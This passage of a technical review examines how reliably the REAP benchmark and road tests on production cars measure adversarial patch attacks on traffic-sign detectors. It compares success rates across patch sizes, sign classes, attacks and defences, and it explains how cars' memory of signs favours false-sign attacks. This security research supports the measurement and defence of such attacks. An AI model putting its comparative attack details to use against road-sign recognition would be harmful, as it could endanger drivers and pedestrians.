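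| Tested step | Method | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Perspective | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Geometry | Affine | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Geometry | Moving and scaling only | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| Lighting | Percentiles, as in REAP | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Lighting | Fitted polynomial | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Lighting | Colour transfer | 0.117 | 0.035 |

The perspective transform reduced the mean corner error by about a third compared with moving and scaling alone. Moving and scaling also gave much less consistent results, probably because they work well on signs that face the camera and badly on tilted ones. The error for REAP's round and triangular signs is probably closer to the affine transform's error.

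The researchers marked the corners of the test signs by hand, so the corner errors don't include mistakes the automatic procedure makes when extracting keypoints from Vistas outlines.

The pixel error of 0.110 equals about 28 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so the rendered patches are similar to the real ones but not identical. The other two lighting methods did almost as well. The polynomial method learns a curve that converts pixel values on a drawn sign to those on the photographed sign, and colour transfer matches the average and spread of the brightness. The differences between the three are too small to show that the percentile method is more realistic, though it is simple to calculate.

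The researchers chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs, so the error on new photographs might be slightly higher. The choice also affects measured attack strength. Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack on REAP-S was 48.1% with the 10th percentile and 53.2% with the 20th.

The small variation between pairs suggests that the lighting formula did not badly fade the patch on any of the 11 test signs. But 11 signs can't represent all 100 types in REAP, and the formula may still work poorly on white signs with little text.

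The lighting test used the real position of each patch, so neither figure measures the combined error of both steps. The published results also compare only corners and pixels. To check more directly whether REAP gives the right attack success rate, the researchers could have run a detector on both photographs in each pair and counted how often the real and rendered patches had the same effect.

### What the rendering leaves out

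REAP treats the light on a sign as uniform. If a tree shades the left half of a sign, the program still gives the whole patch one contrast and one brightness. It also adds no glare or reflections to the patch.

REAP's patches are less realistic in night photographs. FHWA requires US regulatory signs to be illuminated or retroreflective, and a retroreflective surface sends headlight beams back towards the car. An ordinary printed sticker does not, so it would look dark on a brightly lit sign. REAP gives the patch the sign's brightness, which preserves a pattern that a real camera might barely record.

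The blending equation also does not account for objects in front of the sign. If a branch hides the part of the sign where the patch belongs, the program draws the patch over the branch. On a real street, the branch would hide some of the patch, so REAP probably makes attacks on partly hidden signs look stronger than they are.

REAP also doesn't simulate a printer, which can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. The realism test used printed patches, so its pixel error of 0.110 includes some printing error. The attacker can limit printing error by favouring printable colours, as RP2 does.

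The program adds the patch after the camera has taken and processed the photograph. If the car's movement or poor focus blurred the sign, the patch stays sharper than the sign beneath it. The patch also lacks the camera noise and compression errors in the rest of the image. Because Vistas excludes photographs with strong motion blur, the difference in sharpness is probably small in most REAP images.

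REAP renders each attack in a single photograph, so, like Vistas, it cannot show what the detector would output a few frames later.

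## What did REAP find, and how far can its numbers be trusted?

On REAP, a 10-inch square patch raised the false negative rate of three ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. Their tables support this for small patches, but with the largest patches the same detectors failed on half to almost three-quarters of the signs. Some figures in the paper's text also do not match its tables.

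### The detectors and the attacks

The researchers trained three detectors on MTSD images of 1536×2048 pixels: Faster R-CNN; YOLOF, a simplified one-step detector; and DINO, a newer design based on a transformer. (This DINO is not DINOv2-G, the image network that did well in the study of training data by Zimmerli and colleagues.) Faster R-CNN and YOLOF started from a network already trained on ImageNet-1k, a large photograph collection, while DINO started from one trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k, so any advantage of DINO may come from this earlier training rather than its design. The researchers did not add altered copies of the training images, although they think such copies would have made the detectors more robust.

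The attacker has white-box access and computes one patch per sign type from five photographs, or from 50 in REAP-S, which has 11 classes. Hingun's group set these limits to leave enough signs for the test and notes that a real attacker might do better with more photographs.

REAP tested two attacks, RP2 and DPatch. RP2 pushes the detector towards a wrong sign type. DPatch targets everything the detector was trained to predict, including where it draws its boxes and its confidence score for whether a box contains an object. The main results come from DPatch combined with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard procedure for improving a pattern in small steps.

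### Results on 100 sign types

The table gives the FNR on REAP for the three ordinary detectors.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Small (10×10 inches) | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Medium (10×20 inches) | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Large (two of 10×20 inches) | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The paper reports no attack success rate (ASR) for these tests, but the FNR implies a rough minimum:

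ASR ≥ (FNR with patch − FNR without patch) ÷ (1 − FNR without patch)

For the small patch, this gives about 12% for Faster R-CNN, 19% for YOLOF and 21% for DINO. For the large patch, it gives 48%, 67% and 57%, in the same order. The true rates are higher if the patch also made some previously missed signs readable.

DINO missed more signs than Faster R-CNN at every patch size, but its mAP fell less with larger patches. The large patch cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 72.9% to 18.2%, and DINO's from 68.2% to 39.5%. Which detector looks more robust depends on the metric, because FNR, the share of signs missed, is calculated at a single confidence threshold and mAP is not.

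### Real signs compared with drawn signs

Hingun's group also used their synthetic benchmark, which pastes one drawn sign per class into street photographs, to check whether the simpler tests in earlier work give similar results. The attacker computes the patch on 50 of these photographs, and the test uses 2,000 others per class. The comparison covers only REAP-S because the group could not find standard drawings for all 100 sign types in REAP.

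| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Drawn signs | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Small | REAP-S | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium | Drawn signs | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Medium | REAP-S | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Large | Drawn signs | 99.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Large | REAP-S | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

These are attack success rates averaged over the 11 classes. With the small patch, rates were 29 to 50 percentage points higher on drawn signs than on photographed ones. With the large patch, the gap was only 13 to 18 points, partly because the rate on drawn signs can't exceed 100%.

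The small patch also did better on REAP-S than the estimated 12% to 21% on REAP. The attacker had ten times as many photographs per class on REAP-S, which should produce a better patch. REAP-S also has classes that differ only in size. If a patch makes the detector report a small diamond as a large one, that counts as a success, though both signs mean the same thing to a driver. Confusion between sizes probably also explains much of Faster R-CNN's FNR of 20.2% on REAP-S before any attack, compared with 4.3% on REAP.

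### What else differs between the two tests

Unlike the photographed signs, the drawn ones are never turned away from the camera, can appear in the sky or on a car, and carry patches at full brightness and contrast. The attacker also computes the patch on the same drawing that the test uses, whereas on REAP-S one patch for the "circle" class must work on speed limits, no-entry signs and every other kind of round sign.

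The researchers' choice of confidence threshold may add to the gap. In an appendix, Hingun and colleagues explain that they set a separate threshold for the drawn signs so that each detector would miss the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. This could help the attacker. If clean drawn signs are easy to detect, the detector will miss a fifth of them only at a very high threshold. A patch then has to lower the detector's confidence only a little to make it miss the sign.

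The first version of the paper, from 2022, suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. In that version, Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the unpatched drawn signs than of the photographed ones (11.8% vs. 16.2%), but the small patch still succeeded about twice as often on the drawn signs (ASR of 49.6% vs. 24.7%).

The published paper is inconsistent about how the researchers chose the threshold for REAP itself. The main text says they used MTSD's validation images, while the appendix says they used REAP's own unpatched signs, separately for each detector and class. The second method sets the threshold on the same signs used to test the detector, so its FNR before the attack would be slightly lower than on new signs.

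The synthetic results also depend heavily on the settings. The researchers varied the size of the drawing, the range of rotation and the strength of random colour changes, and the rotation setting alone shifted the success rate by 20% to 40% for many signs. Two groups that test on drawn signs could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

### How much of the gap comes from lighting

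Hingun's group switched off one rendering step at a time to see which matters most, and measured the detectors' mAP under attack by the small patch. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Rendering on REAP-S | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Full rendering | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Affine transform in place of perspective | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| Moving and scaling only | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| No matching of the light | 39.3% | 30.6% |

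Omitting relighting lowered mAP by 14 and 17 points, while simplifying the geometry lowered it by at most about three. Hingun and colleagues report that without relighting the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, and they use this to explain why synthetic tests overestimate how effective attacks are.

The gap between drawn and photographed signs was 34 points for Faster R-CNN and 50 for YOLOF, so lighting accounts for a little less than half of it if the effects add up. Geometry adds little. Most of the rest must come from the other differences, such as the single drawing, the background and the threshold, which the paper does not test separately.

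Whether relighting is used affects mAP more than which relighting method is chosen. On Faster R-CNN, the percentile method gave an mAP between 47.4% and 53.3%, depending on the version, and colour transfer gave 49.0%. Even the lowest of these is eight percentage points above the result without relighting.

However, some of the protection may be an artefact of the relighting formula. Relighting by percentiles can nearly erase a patch on a white sign with little text, and many rectangular signs look like that. In the ablation, relighting also had some of its largest effects on rectangles. YOLOF's mAP under attack was 52.3% with relighting and 12.7% without it on medium rectangles, and 58.6% and 28.6% on large ones. The true attack success rate on these signs may therefore be higher than REAP-S suggests. Testing a few printed patches on white rectangular signs would show whether it is.

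### Different signs, very different results

The average of 39.2% for Faster R-CNN combines rates that range from 4% to 89%. The table gives the results for each REAP-S class with the small patch. The share of the sign covered by the patch is calculated from the sizes the researchers assumed, taking a diamond's size as the length of its side.

| Class | Signs | Share covered | ASR on REAP-S | ASR on drawn signs |
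|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 317 | 18% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| Square | 1,075 | 18% | 80.1% | 100% |
| Triangle | 636 | 18% | 65.7% | 99.5% |
| Small rectangle | 715 | 23% | 62.0% | 100% |
| Medium rectangle | 544 | 9% | 34.0% | 50.8% |
| Octagon | 637 | 9% | 27.7% | 97.5% |
| Circle | 7,971 | 15% | 26.2% | 98.8% |
| Pentagon | 133 | about 10% | 26.0% | about 39% |
| Large rectangle | 361 | 6% | 10.2% | 84.8% |
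| Large diamond | 1,435 | 8% | 6.1% | 17.0% |
| Upside-down triangle | 824 | 10% | 3.8% | 16.4% |

(The pentagon's rate on drawn signs follows from the published average and the other ten classes.)

The patch succeeded on more than 60% of signs in the four classes where it covers at least 18% of the sign's surface, and on no more than 34% in the other classes. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on coverage, so the same patch would probably work more often on the smaller signs of ordinary roads than on the expressway-sized signs that REAP-S assumes.

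Coverage is not the only cause, because the patch covers about the same share of an octagon as of an upside-down triangle but succeeded seven times as often on the octagon. The number of examples may also matter for the two sizes of diamond. Large diamonds outnumber small ones by more than four to one in REAP-S. If they are also more common in MTSD, a detector might default to "large" when the size is unclear, and a slight disturbance from the patch would be enough to make it misclassify a small diamond.

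The octagon row covers stop signs, the usual target in attack studies. The small patch succeeded on 27.7% of them with Faster R-CNN, 18.6% with YOLOF and only 2.0% with DINO. On drawn stop signs, the rates were 97.5% for Faster R-CNN and 86.5% for YOLOF, so a test on drawings would have greatly overstated the danger.

An average over classes gives the 133 pentagons as much weight as the 7,971 circles. Weighting each class by its number of signs gives:

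(7,971 × 26.2% + 636 × 65.7% + 824 × 3.8% + …) ÷ 14,648 ≈ 31.7%

The same calculation gives 30.2% for YOLOF and 26.4% for DINO. These figures are approximate because the counts include the signs used to compute the patches and those the detector missed anyway. The average over signs is lower mainly because circles make up 54% of the benchmark and are fairly hard to attack.

The rates for small classes are also less certain. All four published pentagon results for Faster R-CNN correspond to whole numbers of signs out of 73, which is probably how many pentagons the detector recognized before the attack. A rate of 26% on 73 signs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

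### Can drawn signs predict anything?

Hingun's group write that success rates on REAP-S and on drawings have no clear relationship, and that the order of the classes is not preserved. The table above shows more agreement. For Faster R-CNN, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.87, where 1 means identical order. The same two classes are hardest in both tests, and the same four are easiest.

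With YOLOF, seven of the 11 classes reached a success rate of 100% on drawn signs, so the test could not distinguish between them. On REAP-S, the rates for the same seven classes ranged from 25.4% to 89.0%. The other four classes were the four hardest in both tests.

Tests on drawn signs can give a rough idea of which signs are hard to attack, at least with the small patch and the default settings, but they can't be used to predict how often an attack will work on photographed signs. For Faster R-CNN, attack success rates were near 99% for both drawn circles and drawn triangles, but 26.2% for photographed circles and 65.7% for photographed triangles.

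### The headline claims and the tables

The paper's text says that the small patch raises the FNR on REAP-S by 8 to 12 percentage points. The table it refers to shows much larger increases:

| Detector | FNR without patch | FNR with small patch | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 50.5% | 30.3 points |
| YOLOF | 17.1% | 48.6% | 31.5 points |
| DINO | 12.8% | 36.2% | 23.4 points |

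The stated increase for REAP, 11 to 18 points, is correct. The lower range for REAP-S may come from earlier results, but it does not match the averages in the first version either. Readers should use the figures in the table.

REAP concludes that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on "less than 28%" of signs and a defended one on 1%. On REAP-S, the 28% figure fits only DINO, whose attack success rate is 28.0% averaged over classes and about 26% averaged over signs. Faster R-CNN and YOLOF are above 30% by either average. The 1% figure also fits only DINO, since the small patch succeeded on 5.1% of signs with the defended Faster R-CNN and 12.7% with the defended YOLOF. On REAP's 100 types, the minimum rates of 12% to 21% for undefended detectors are compatible with the 28% figure.

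Both figures apply only to the small patch. With the large one, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of signs in REAP-S for every undefended detector. Hingun's group point out that Eykholt's and Zhao's groups used patches of about this size on real stop signs, and that their high success rates are consistent with these results. REAP therefore does not contradict the best-known sticker attacks, but it does show that a much smaller sticker usually fails.

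REAP argues that the small patch is weak by comparing it with faint changes to every pixel of an image, which succeed more than 90% of the time. Nobody can make such changes on a street, so earlier patches of the same size would be a better comparison. The researchers also argue that people would notice a 10-inch patch and remove it. Removing it would shorten the attack, but the attack could still work before then.

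The results also changed between the two versions of the paper. For the small patch on Faster R-CNN, the average over classes rose from 24.7% to 39.2%, and the rate on octagons (stop signs) rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. The researchers also changed the lighting formula, but in a direction that weakens the attack, so the increase must come from other changes, such as the switch from the ShapeShifter attack to DPatch, or differences in the detector and its threshold. A tenfold difference on stop signs within one group's work is a good reason not to treat any single REAP figure as the effect of patch size alone.

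### Stronger attacks

A low success rate can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack is poor. In their appendix, Hingun and colleagues compare four attacks on REAP-S, combining RP2 and DPatch with each of two optimization procedures, PGD and Adam.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 with Adam | 39.0% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| RP2 with PGD | 37.9% | 45.4% | 31.6% |
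| DPatch with Adam | 41.2% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| DPatch with PGD (main results) | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |

The attack used for the main results was the weakest of the four on both YOLOF and DINO. Hingun's group chose it because it worked consistently well against defended detectors, and they write that RP2 and DPatch did not differ significantly. On YOLOF, however, the strongest and weakest attacks are nine points apart. Using the best of the four attacks for each class would raise the rates to about 43% on Faster R-CNN, 48% on YOLOF and 32% on DINO. These are still well below the rates on drawn signs, so the main finding holds whichever of the four attacks is used.

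The researchers also tried to make the patches more robust by adding random colour changes and noise while computing them. On REAP, the highest FNR this produced for Faster R-CNN was 16.1%, up from 15.4% without it.

Per-instance attacks, which compute a new patch for each photographed sign, did better. In the first version of the paper, they succeeded about 40% more often than per-class attacks on average, in relative terms. The published version reports them only for defended detectors. With the small patch, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% for DINO. (The 17.7% comes from RP2 with Adam, which worked better on the defended YOLOF than DPatch did.)

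These rates show what one attack achieved, and other attacks might do better. Hingun's group treat the rates as an upper bound on every other kind of attack, which would be true if the computation had found the best possible patch for each sign. It used only 100 steps per patch, compared with 1,000 for a per-class patch, and still took about a week on one graphics card. More steps or a better method might find stronger patches, and the researchers suggest that existing attacks may be far from optimal.

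### Detectors trained on patched signs

The researchers used adversarial training as their defence, computing a new DPatch pattern for each sign in five steps. They put each pattern at a random place so that the defence would not depend on one position. They also started each pattern from the one computed in the previous pass through the data, so that five steps would produce a stronger pattern.

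| Patch | Faster R-CNN, FNR on REAP | Faster R-CNN, ASR on REAP-S | YOLOF, FNR on REAP | YOLOF, ASR on REAP-S | DINO, FNR on REAP | DINO, ASR on REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – | 21.0% | – | 9.4% | – |
| Small | 3.8% | 5.1% | 22.5% | 12.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 6.1% | 23.5% | 27.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Large | 13.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the effect of the small patch on REAP, and Hingun and colleagues suggest that such training may be enough to protect against patch attacks in the real world. For the large patch, the results support this only for DINO. Even after adversarial training, YOLOF failed on more than half of REAP's signs, and the attack succeeded against both YOLOF and Faster R-CNN on more than half of the signs in REAP-S.

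A researcher who tested only on the synthetic benchmark's drawn signs could have dismissed this defence, which works fairly well on photographed signs. On the drawn signs, the small patch succeeded against the defended YOLOF in 73.4% of cases, nearly the same as against the undefended Faster R-CNN (73.1%). On the photographed signs in REAP-S, it succeeded in 12.7% of cases against YOLOF and 39.2% against Faster R-CNN.

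The paper's conclusion says that adversarial training lowers mAP on unpatched images by about five points, but the REAP results show no such drop. The mAP on unpatched signs rose from 72.9% to 73.3% for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8% to 55.0% for YOLOF and from 68.2% to 74.2% for DINO. The drop may have appeared on other images, such as those in MTSD, but the paper does not say which images the five-point figure comes from.

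### Is the defended DINO really robust?

The defended DINO did better with patches than without them. On REAP, the small patch cut its FNR from 9.4% to 1.8% and raised its mAP from 74.2% to 80.6%. A detector that ignored the patch would have scored about the same with and without it. On their conference poster, Hingun and colleagues describe adversarial training as very effective but say it seems to overfit to the attack. DINO may have learned that this kind of pattern marks a traffic sign. If so, a different pattern might be more harmful, and a similar pattern on a wall might make the detector report a sign that is not there. The tests count only lost and misread signs, so they would not reveal such false alarms.

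The other designs show some evidence of overfitting to the attack used in training. RP2 worked better (17.7%) than DPatch (12.7%) against the defended YOLOF, which was trained on DPatch patterns. A Faster R-CNN trained on RP2 patterns was likewise more vulnerable to DPatch than to RP2, at up to 8.4% compared with 5.2%. But the Faster R-CNN trained on DPatch resisted RP2 better than it resisted DPatch.

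The researchers also looked for obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the detector harder to fool. One symptom is that a patch computed against another network works better than one computed against the detector itself. Such transferred patches were usually weaker, so the researchers concluded that there was no sign of the problem, but they do not discuss the exceptions. In the largest exception, the defended Faster R-CNN was fooled on 7.0% of signs by patches computed against the defended YOLOF and on 5.1% by its own per-class patches. Against the defended DINO, patches from the defended YOLOF (0.2%) and from drawn signs (0.4%) also did slightly better than its own (0.1%). The differences are small, but they suggest that the white-box attack had not found the strongest patch.

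The most revealing test used a patch of 50×50 inches, larger than any of the signs. On REAP-S, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the other five detectors but only 66% against the defended DINO. Hingun's group suggest that DINO relied on shape, since the outline of each sign was still visible and REAP-S classifies signs only by shape and size. DINO mostly confused signs of the same shape but different sizes, which fits this explanation. The attack succeeded on 94.5% of large diamonds and only 2.0% of small ones, so DINO probably labelled nearly every diamond as small.

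On REAP, where shape alone can't distinguish all 100 types, the success rate rose to 78%. This supports the explanation but also raises a doubt about the attack, because success should be close to 100% except on types with a unique shape, such as stop signs. Someone who can cover a whole speed limit sign can print another speed limit on it, and any working detector should then report the wrong limit.

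Comparing the two attacks strengthens this doubt. On fully covered round signs in REAP-S, DPatch succeeded 46.7% of the time and RP2 only 9.4%. Both attacks could change every visible part of the sign, so RP2 evidently missed patterns that would have worked, and DPatch may have missed others. The researchers mention this possibility and call for more research before anyone relies on the result. The 0.1% attack success rate against the defended DINO with the small patch is therefore good evidence that the model resists these attacks, but weak evidence that no small patch could fool it.

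### Has anyone repeated the tests?

A limited search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that reports new results on REAP. The figures above all come from the group that built the benchmark, and no other group seems to have confirmed or corrected them. Checking them would be fairly easy, because the code and data are public and the evaluation takes only hours. The most useful first test would be a new attack on the defended DINO.

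Recent comparisons of patch attacks in general are wider than REAP's. *PADetBench* (2025) covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations, while the published REAP tests cover two attacks and three detector designs. In *PBCAT*, which proposes a form of adversarial training for detectors, Li (2025) argues that most defences deal only with patches, the simplest kind of physical attack, and neglect others such as adversarial textures. REAP's favourable results for adversarial training are also limited to patches.

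Naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, are difficult to defend against. In their benchmark of patch defences, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a difference in data distribution between these patches and the ones a defence has learned to handle, rather than to fine detail, which researchers had commonly blamed. This bears on the question of overfitting because REAP's defended detectors trained on patterns from a single attack. A patch that looks like an ordinary sticker would therefore be a harder and more realistic test for them.

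## Do results on these datasets predict results on real roads?

A success rate on LISA or REAP measures how often an attack fooled one network on photographs that researchers had collected. Checking whether that rate holds elsewhere means testing the network on new photographs or the attack on a real car. Researchers have done both, mostly on a very small scale.

### LISA-CNN on Google Street View

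Three studies by the same two researchers attacked LISA-CNN by digitally altering Google Street View pictures, which were not in its training data. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) added shadows to photographs of five American signs. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* pasted nine computer-generated snowballs, one at a time, onto five signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* tested six combinations of one or two black or white rectangles on three signs.

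| Study | Signs | Correct without the attack | Misclassified with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etim, shadows | 5 | 15 of 15 older photographs of the same signs | 5 of 5 |
| *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* | 5 | 5 of 5 | 43 of 45 |
| *Adversarial Universal Stickers* | 3 | 3 of 3 | About 16 of 18 |

The snowball and sticker studies probably share photographs, because both report confidence scores of 85.42% for the stop sign and 76.51% for the merge sign before the attack. The three rows therefore cover perhaps half a dozen different signs.

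In the snowball and sticker studies, LISA-CNN classified every unaltered photograph correctly, so the change of data alone did not cause the errors. The new photographs could still have made the network easier to attack, for example by lowering its confidence, but the snowball results show no sign of this. The yield sign had the lowest confidence before the attack (68.30%), yet it was the only sign that withstood any of the snowballs. To settle the question, researchers would have to put the same snowballs on LISA signs kept out of training and compare the success rates.

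Five signs are also too few to give a good estimate of LISA-CNN's accuracy on Street View. A network that classified only 55% of such signs correctly would still get all five right about one time in 20. The photographs were probably easy, too. Etim notes that Street View pictures mostly show clear, sunny days, and chose between two retrieval methods to get the best image of each sign. LISA's footage also shows mostly fine weather, so the change from LISA to Street View was mild. Signs from another country would be a harder test. Zhao and colleagues, who built TS-1M, warn that networks trained on one region's signs often do much worse in another, even on sign types that are nominally the same.

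The success rates are high partly because the researchers kept the sticker or snowball position that worked best. The snowball result, 43 of 45, is therefore the share of cases in which a harmful position exists, and a snowball thrown at a sign would probably land somewhere else. Some of the stickers were also very large. The black sticker that worked best measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions and may cause errors simply by covering the symbol.

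### A test track in 2019

The earliest test on a production car started from GTSRB. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on the dataset's eight types of speed limit sign, reaching 98% and 98.5% accuracy. They extended the DARTS method to compute grey patterns for the whole sign face that could pass for wear or sun damage. They had no access to the car's recognizer, so they hoped that patterns computed on their own classifiers would also fool it. At first they expected this to work for fewer than 5% of the signs.

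Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they screened the designs on a television:

1. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles.
2. A classifier that had played no part in computing the patterns labelled the photographs.
3. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly.
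4. The researchers picked the final designs from these by hand, printed them and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

A car then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers recorded its recognizer's output. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the recognizer, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate covers only designs that had already passed a strict selection. If Morgulis and colleagues printed 30 signs, a guess based on their remark that a few dozen candidates remained, then 12 of 1,500 designs, or 0.8%, were shown to fool the car. How many of the rest would have fooled it is unknown. The rate also depends on the definition of success. They counted a sign as a success if it froze the recognizer for about a minute, as some did, and as a failure if the car showed no sign at all. A study of attacks that hide signs would count the second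 outcome as a success.

The experiment showed that a pattern computed on GTSRB crops can fool a recognizer sold to the public. It used one unnamed car, now at least seven years old, so it cannot show how often such patterns would fool current systems.

### Four production cars and 30 attacks

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, for the security conference NDSS 2025) reports the broadest test on production cars so far. The group borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They name five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but by agreement with the manufacturers do not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

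They chose three attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar networks in physical tests, and used them to hide a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The attacks were RP2, the stop sign attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), and a 2022 attack called FTE, which had reportedly fooled one unidentified production car. None of the three had public code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each pattern on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

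The cars drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs. The table shows how many of the six patterns (three attacks, each with two substitutes) worked.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that worked | Remembers signs |
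|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked: RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks. The gap is large, but the earlier rates come mostly from individual frames and the new one from whole approaches to a sign, so they aren't directly comparable.

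With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 zeros may come from attacks that sometimes work. It is much less likely that many of them do.

The study also provides little direct evidence about GTSRB, LISA or Mapillary, because its substitute detectors were trained on COCO for the stop sign and on ARTS, a dataset of American signs, for the speed limit sign. It does test RP2, which researchers first tried on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and RP2 worked in one of its ten combinations.

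### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store a sign after detecting it once. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 reacted as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

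Memory changes what an attack has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must work every time the car has a chance to detect and store it. To make a sign appear where there is none, it has to work only once. If the chances are independent, the success rates for a whole approach are:

hiding = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>m</sub>

appearing = 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *f*<sub>m</sub>)

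Here *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>m</sub> are the attack's success rates on successive stretches of road. The number of stretches is *m* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is how long the car must detect a sign before storing it.

Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs one second to store the sign, so it has four chances, one every 10 metres. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time on each 10-metre stretch has a 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, chance of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 20% of the time on each stretch has a 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. A test on single images would rank the two attacks in the opposite order.

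Averaging an attack's success rate over distances can be even more misleading. If an attack never hides the sign during the first half of the approach and always hides it during the second, its average success rate is 50%, but a car that remembers the signs it has detected will always display the sign.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed stop signs filmed from up to 30 metres away, and they had full access to the detector they attacked. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

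| Hiding attack | Average over distances | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 scores so low because it rarely hid the sign between 5 and 10 metres. The result also depends heavily on the storage time, which the researchers know only to be at most about one second. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if storage takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

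The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that results on different stretches are independent. If an attack fails mainly because of the light on a particular day, it will tend to succeed or fail on all stretches together, and multiplying the rates will make it look weaker than it is. The tests on cars fit this pattern, since every combination worked either in all three runs or in none.

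The same problem arises in converting a REAP score to a success rate for a whole approach to a sign. The small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 27.7% of octagonal signs, each photographed once. If the detector had four independent chances to detect a stop sign during an approach, the patch would hide the sign all four times in only 0.6% of approaches. But if the patch always works on some signs and never on others, the rate for a whole approach is still 27.7%. The photographs can't show where between 0% and 27.7% the true rate lies.

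Memory cannot explain all the failures on the road either. All six patterns failed on C1, the only car without memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled was C2, which has it. Differences between the cars' networks must therefore matter too, perhaps more than memory does.

Nobody has measured how a car's memory of earlier readings affects the error that GTSRB and LISA crops are best suited to test, which is reading one sign as another. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, an attacker who wants the car to display a false speed limit has to succeed on the last stretch before the sign. If it doesn't, the attacker has to succeed on the first stretch, when the sign is still small in the image and the camera records little of the pattern.

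### Tests since then

A car's memory should make false signs a greater danger than hidden ones, and a later test on cars is consistent with this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector reports as a traffic sign. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times per scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

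The speed limit detectors in this study were trained on TT100K, so in this case an attack developed with a street-scene dataset transferred to cars on sale. This does not show that patches on real signs would also transfer, because the attack was new and designed to transfer, and a false sign needs to be detected only once.

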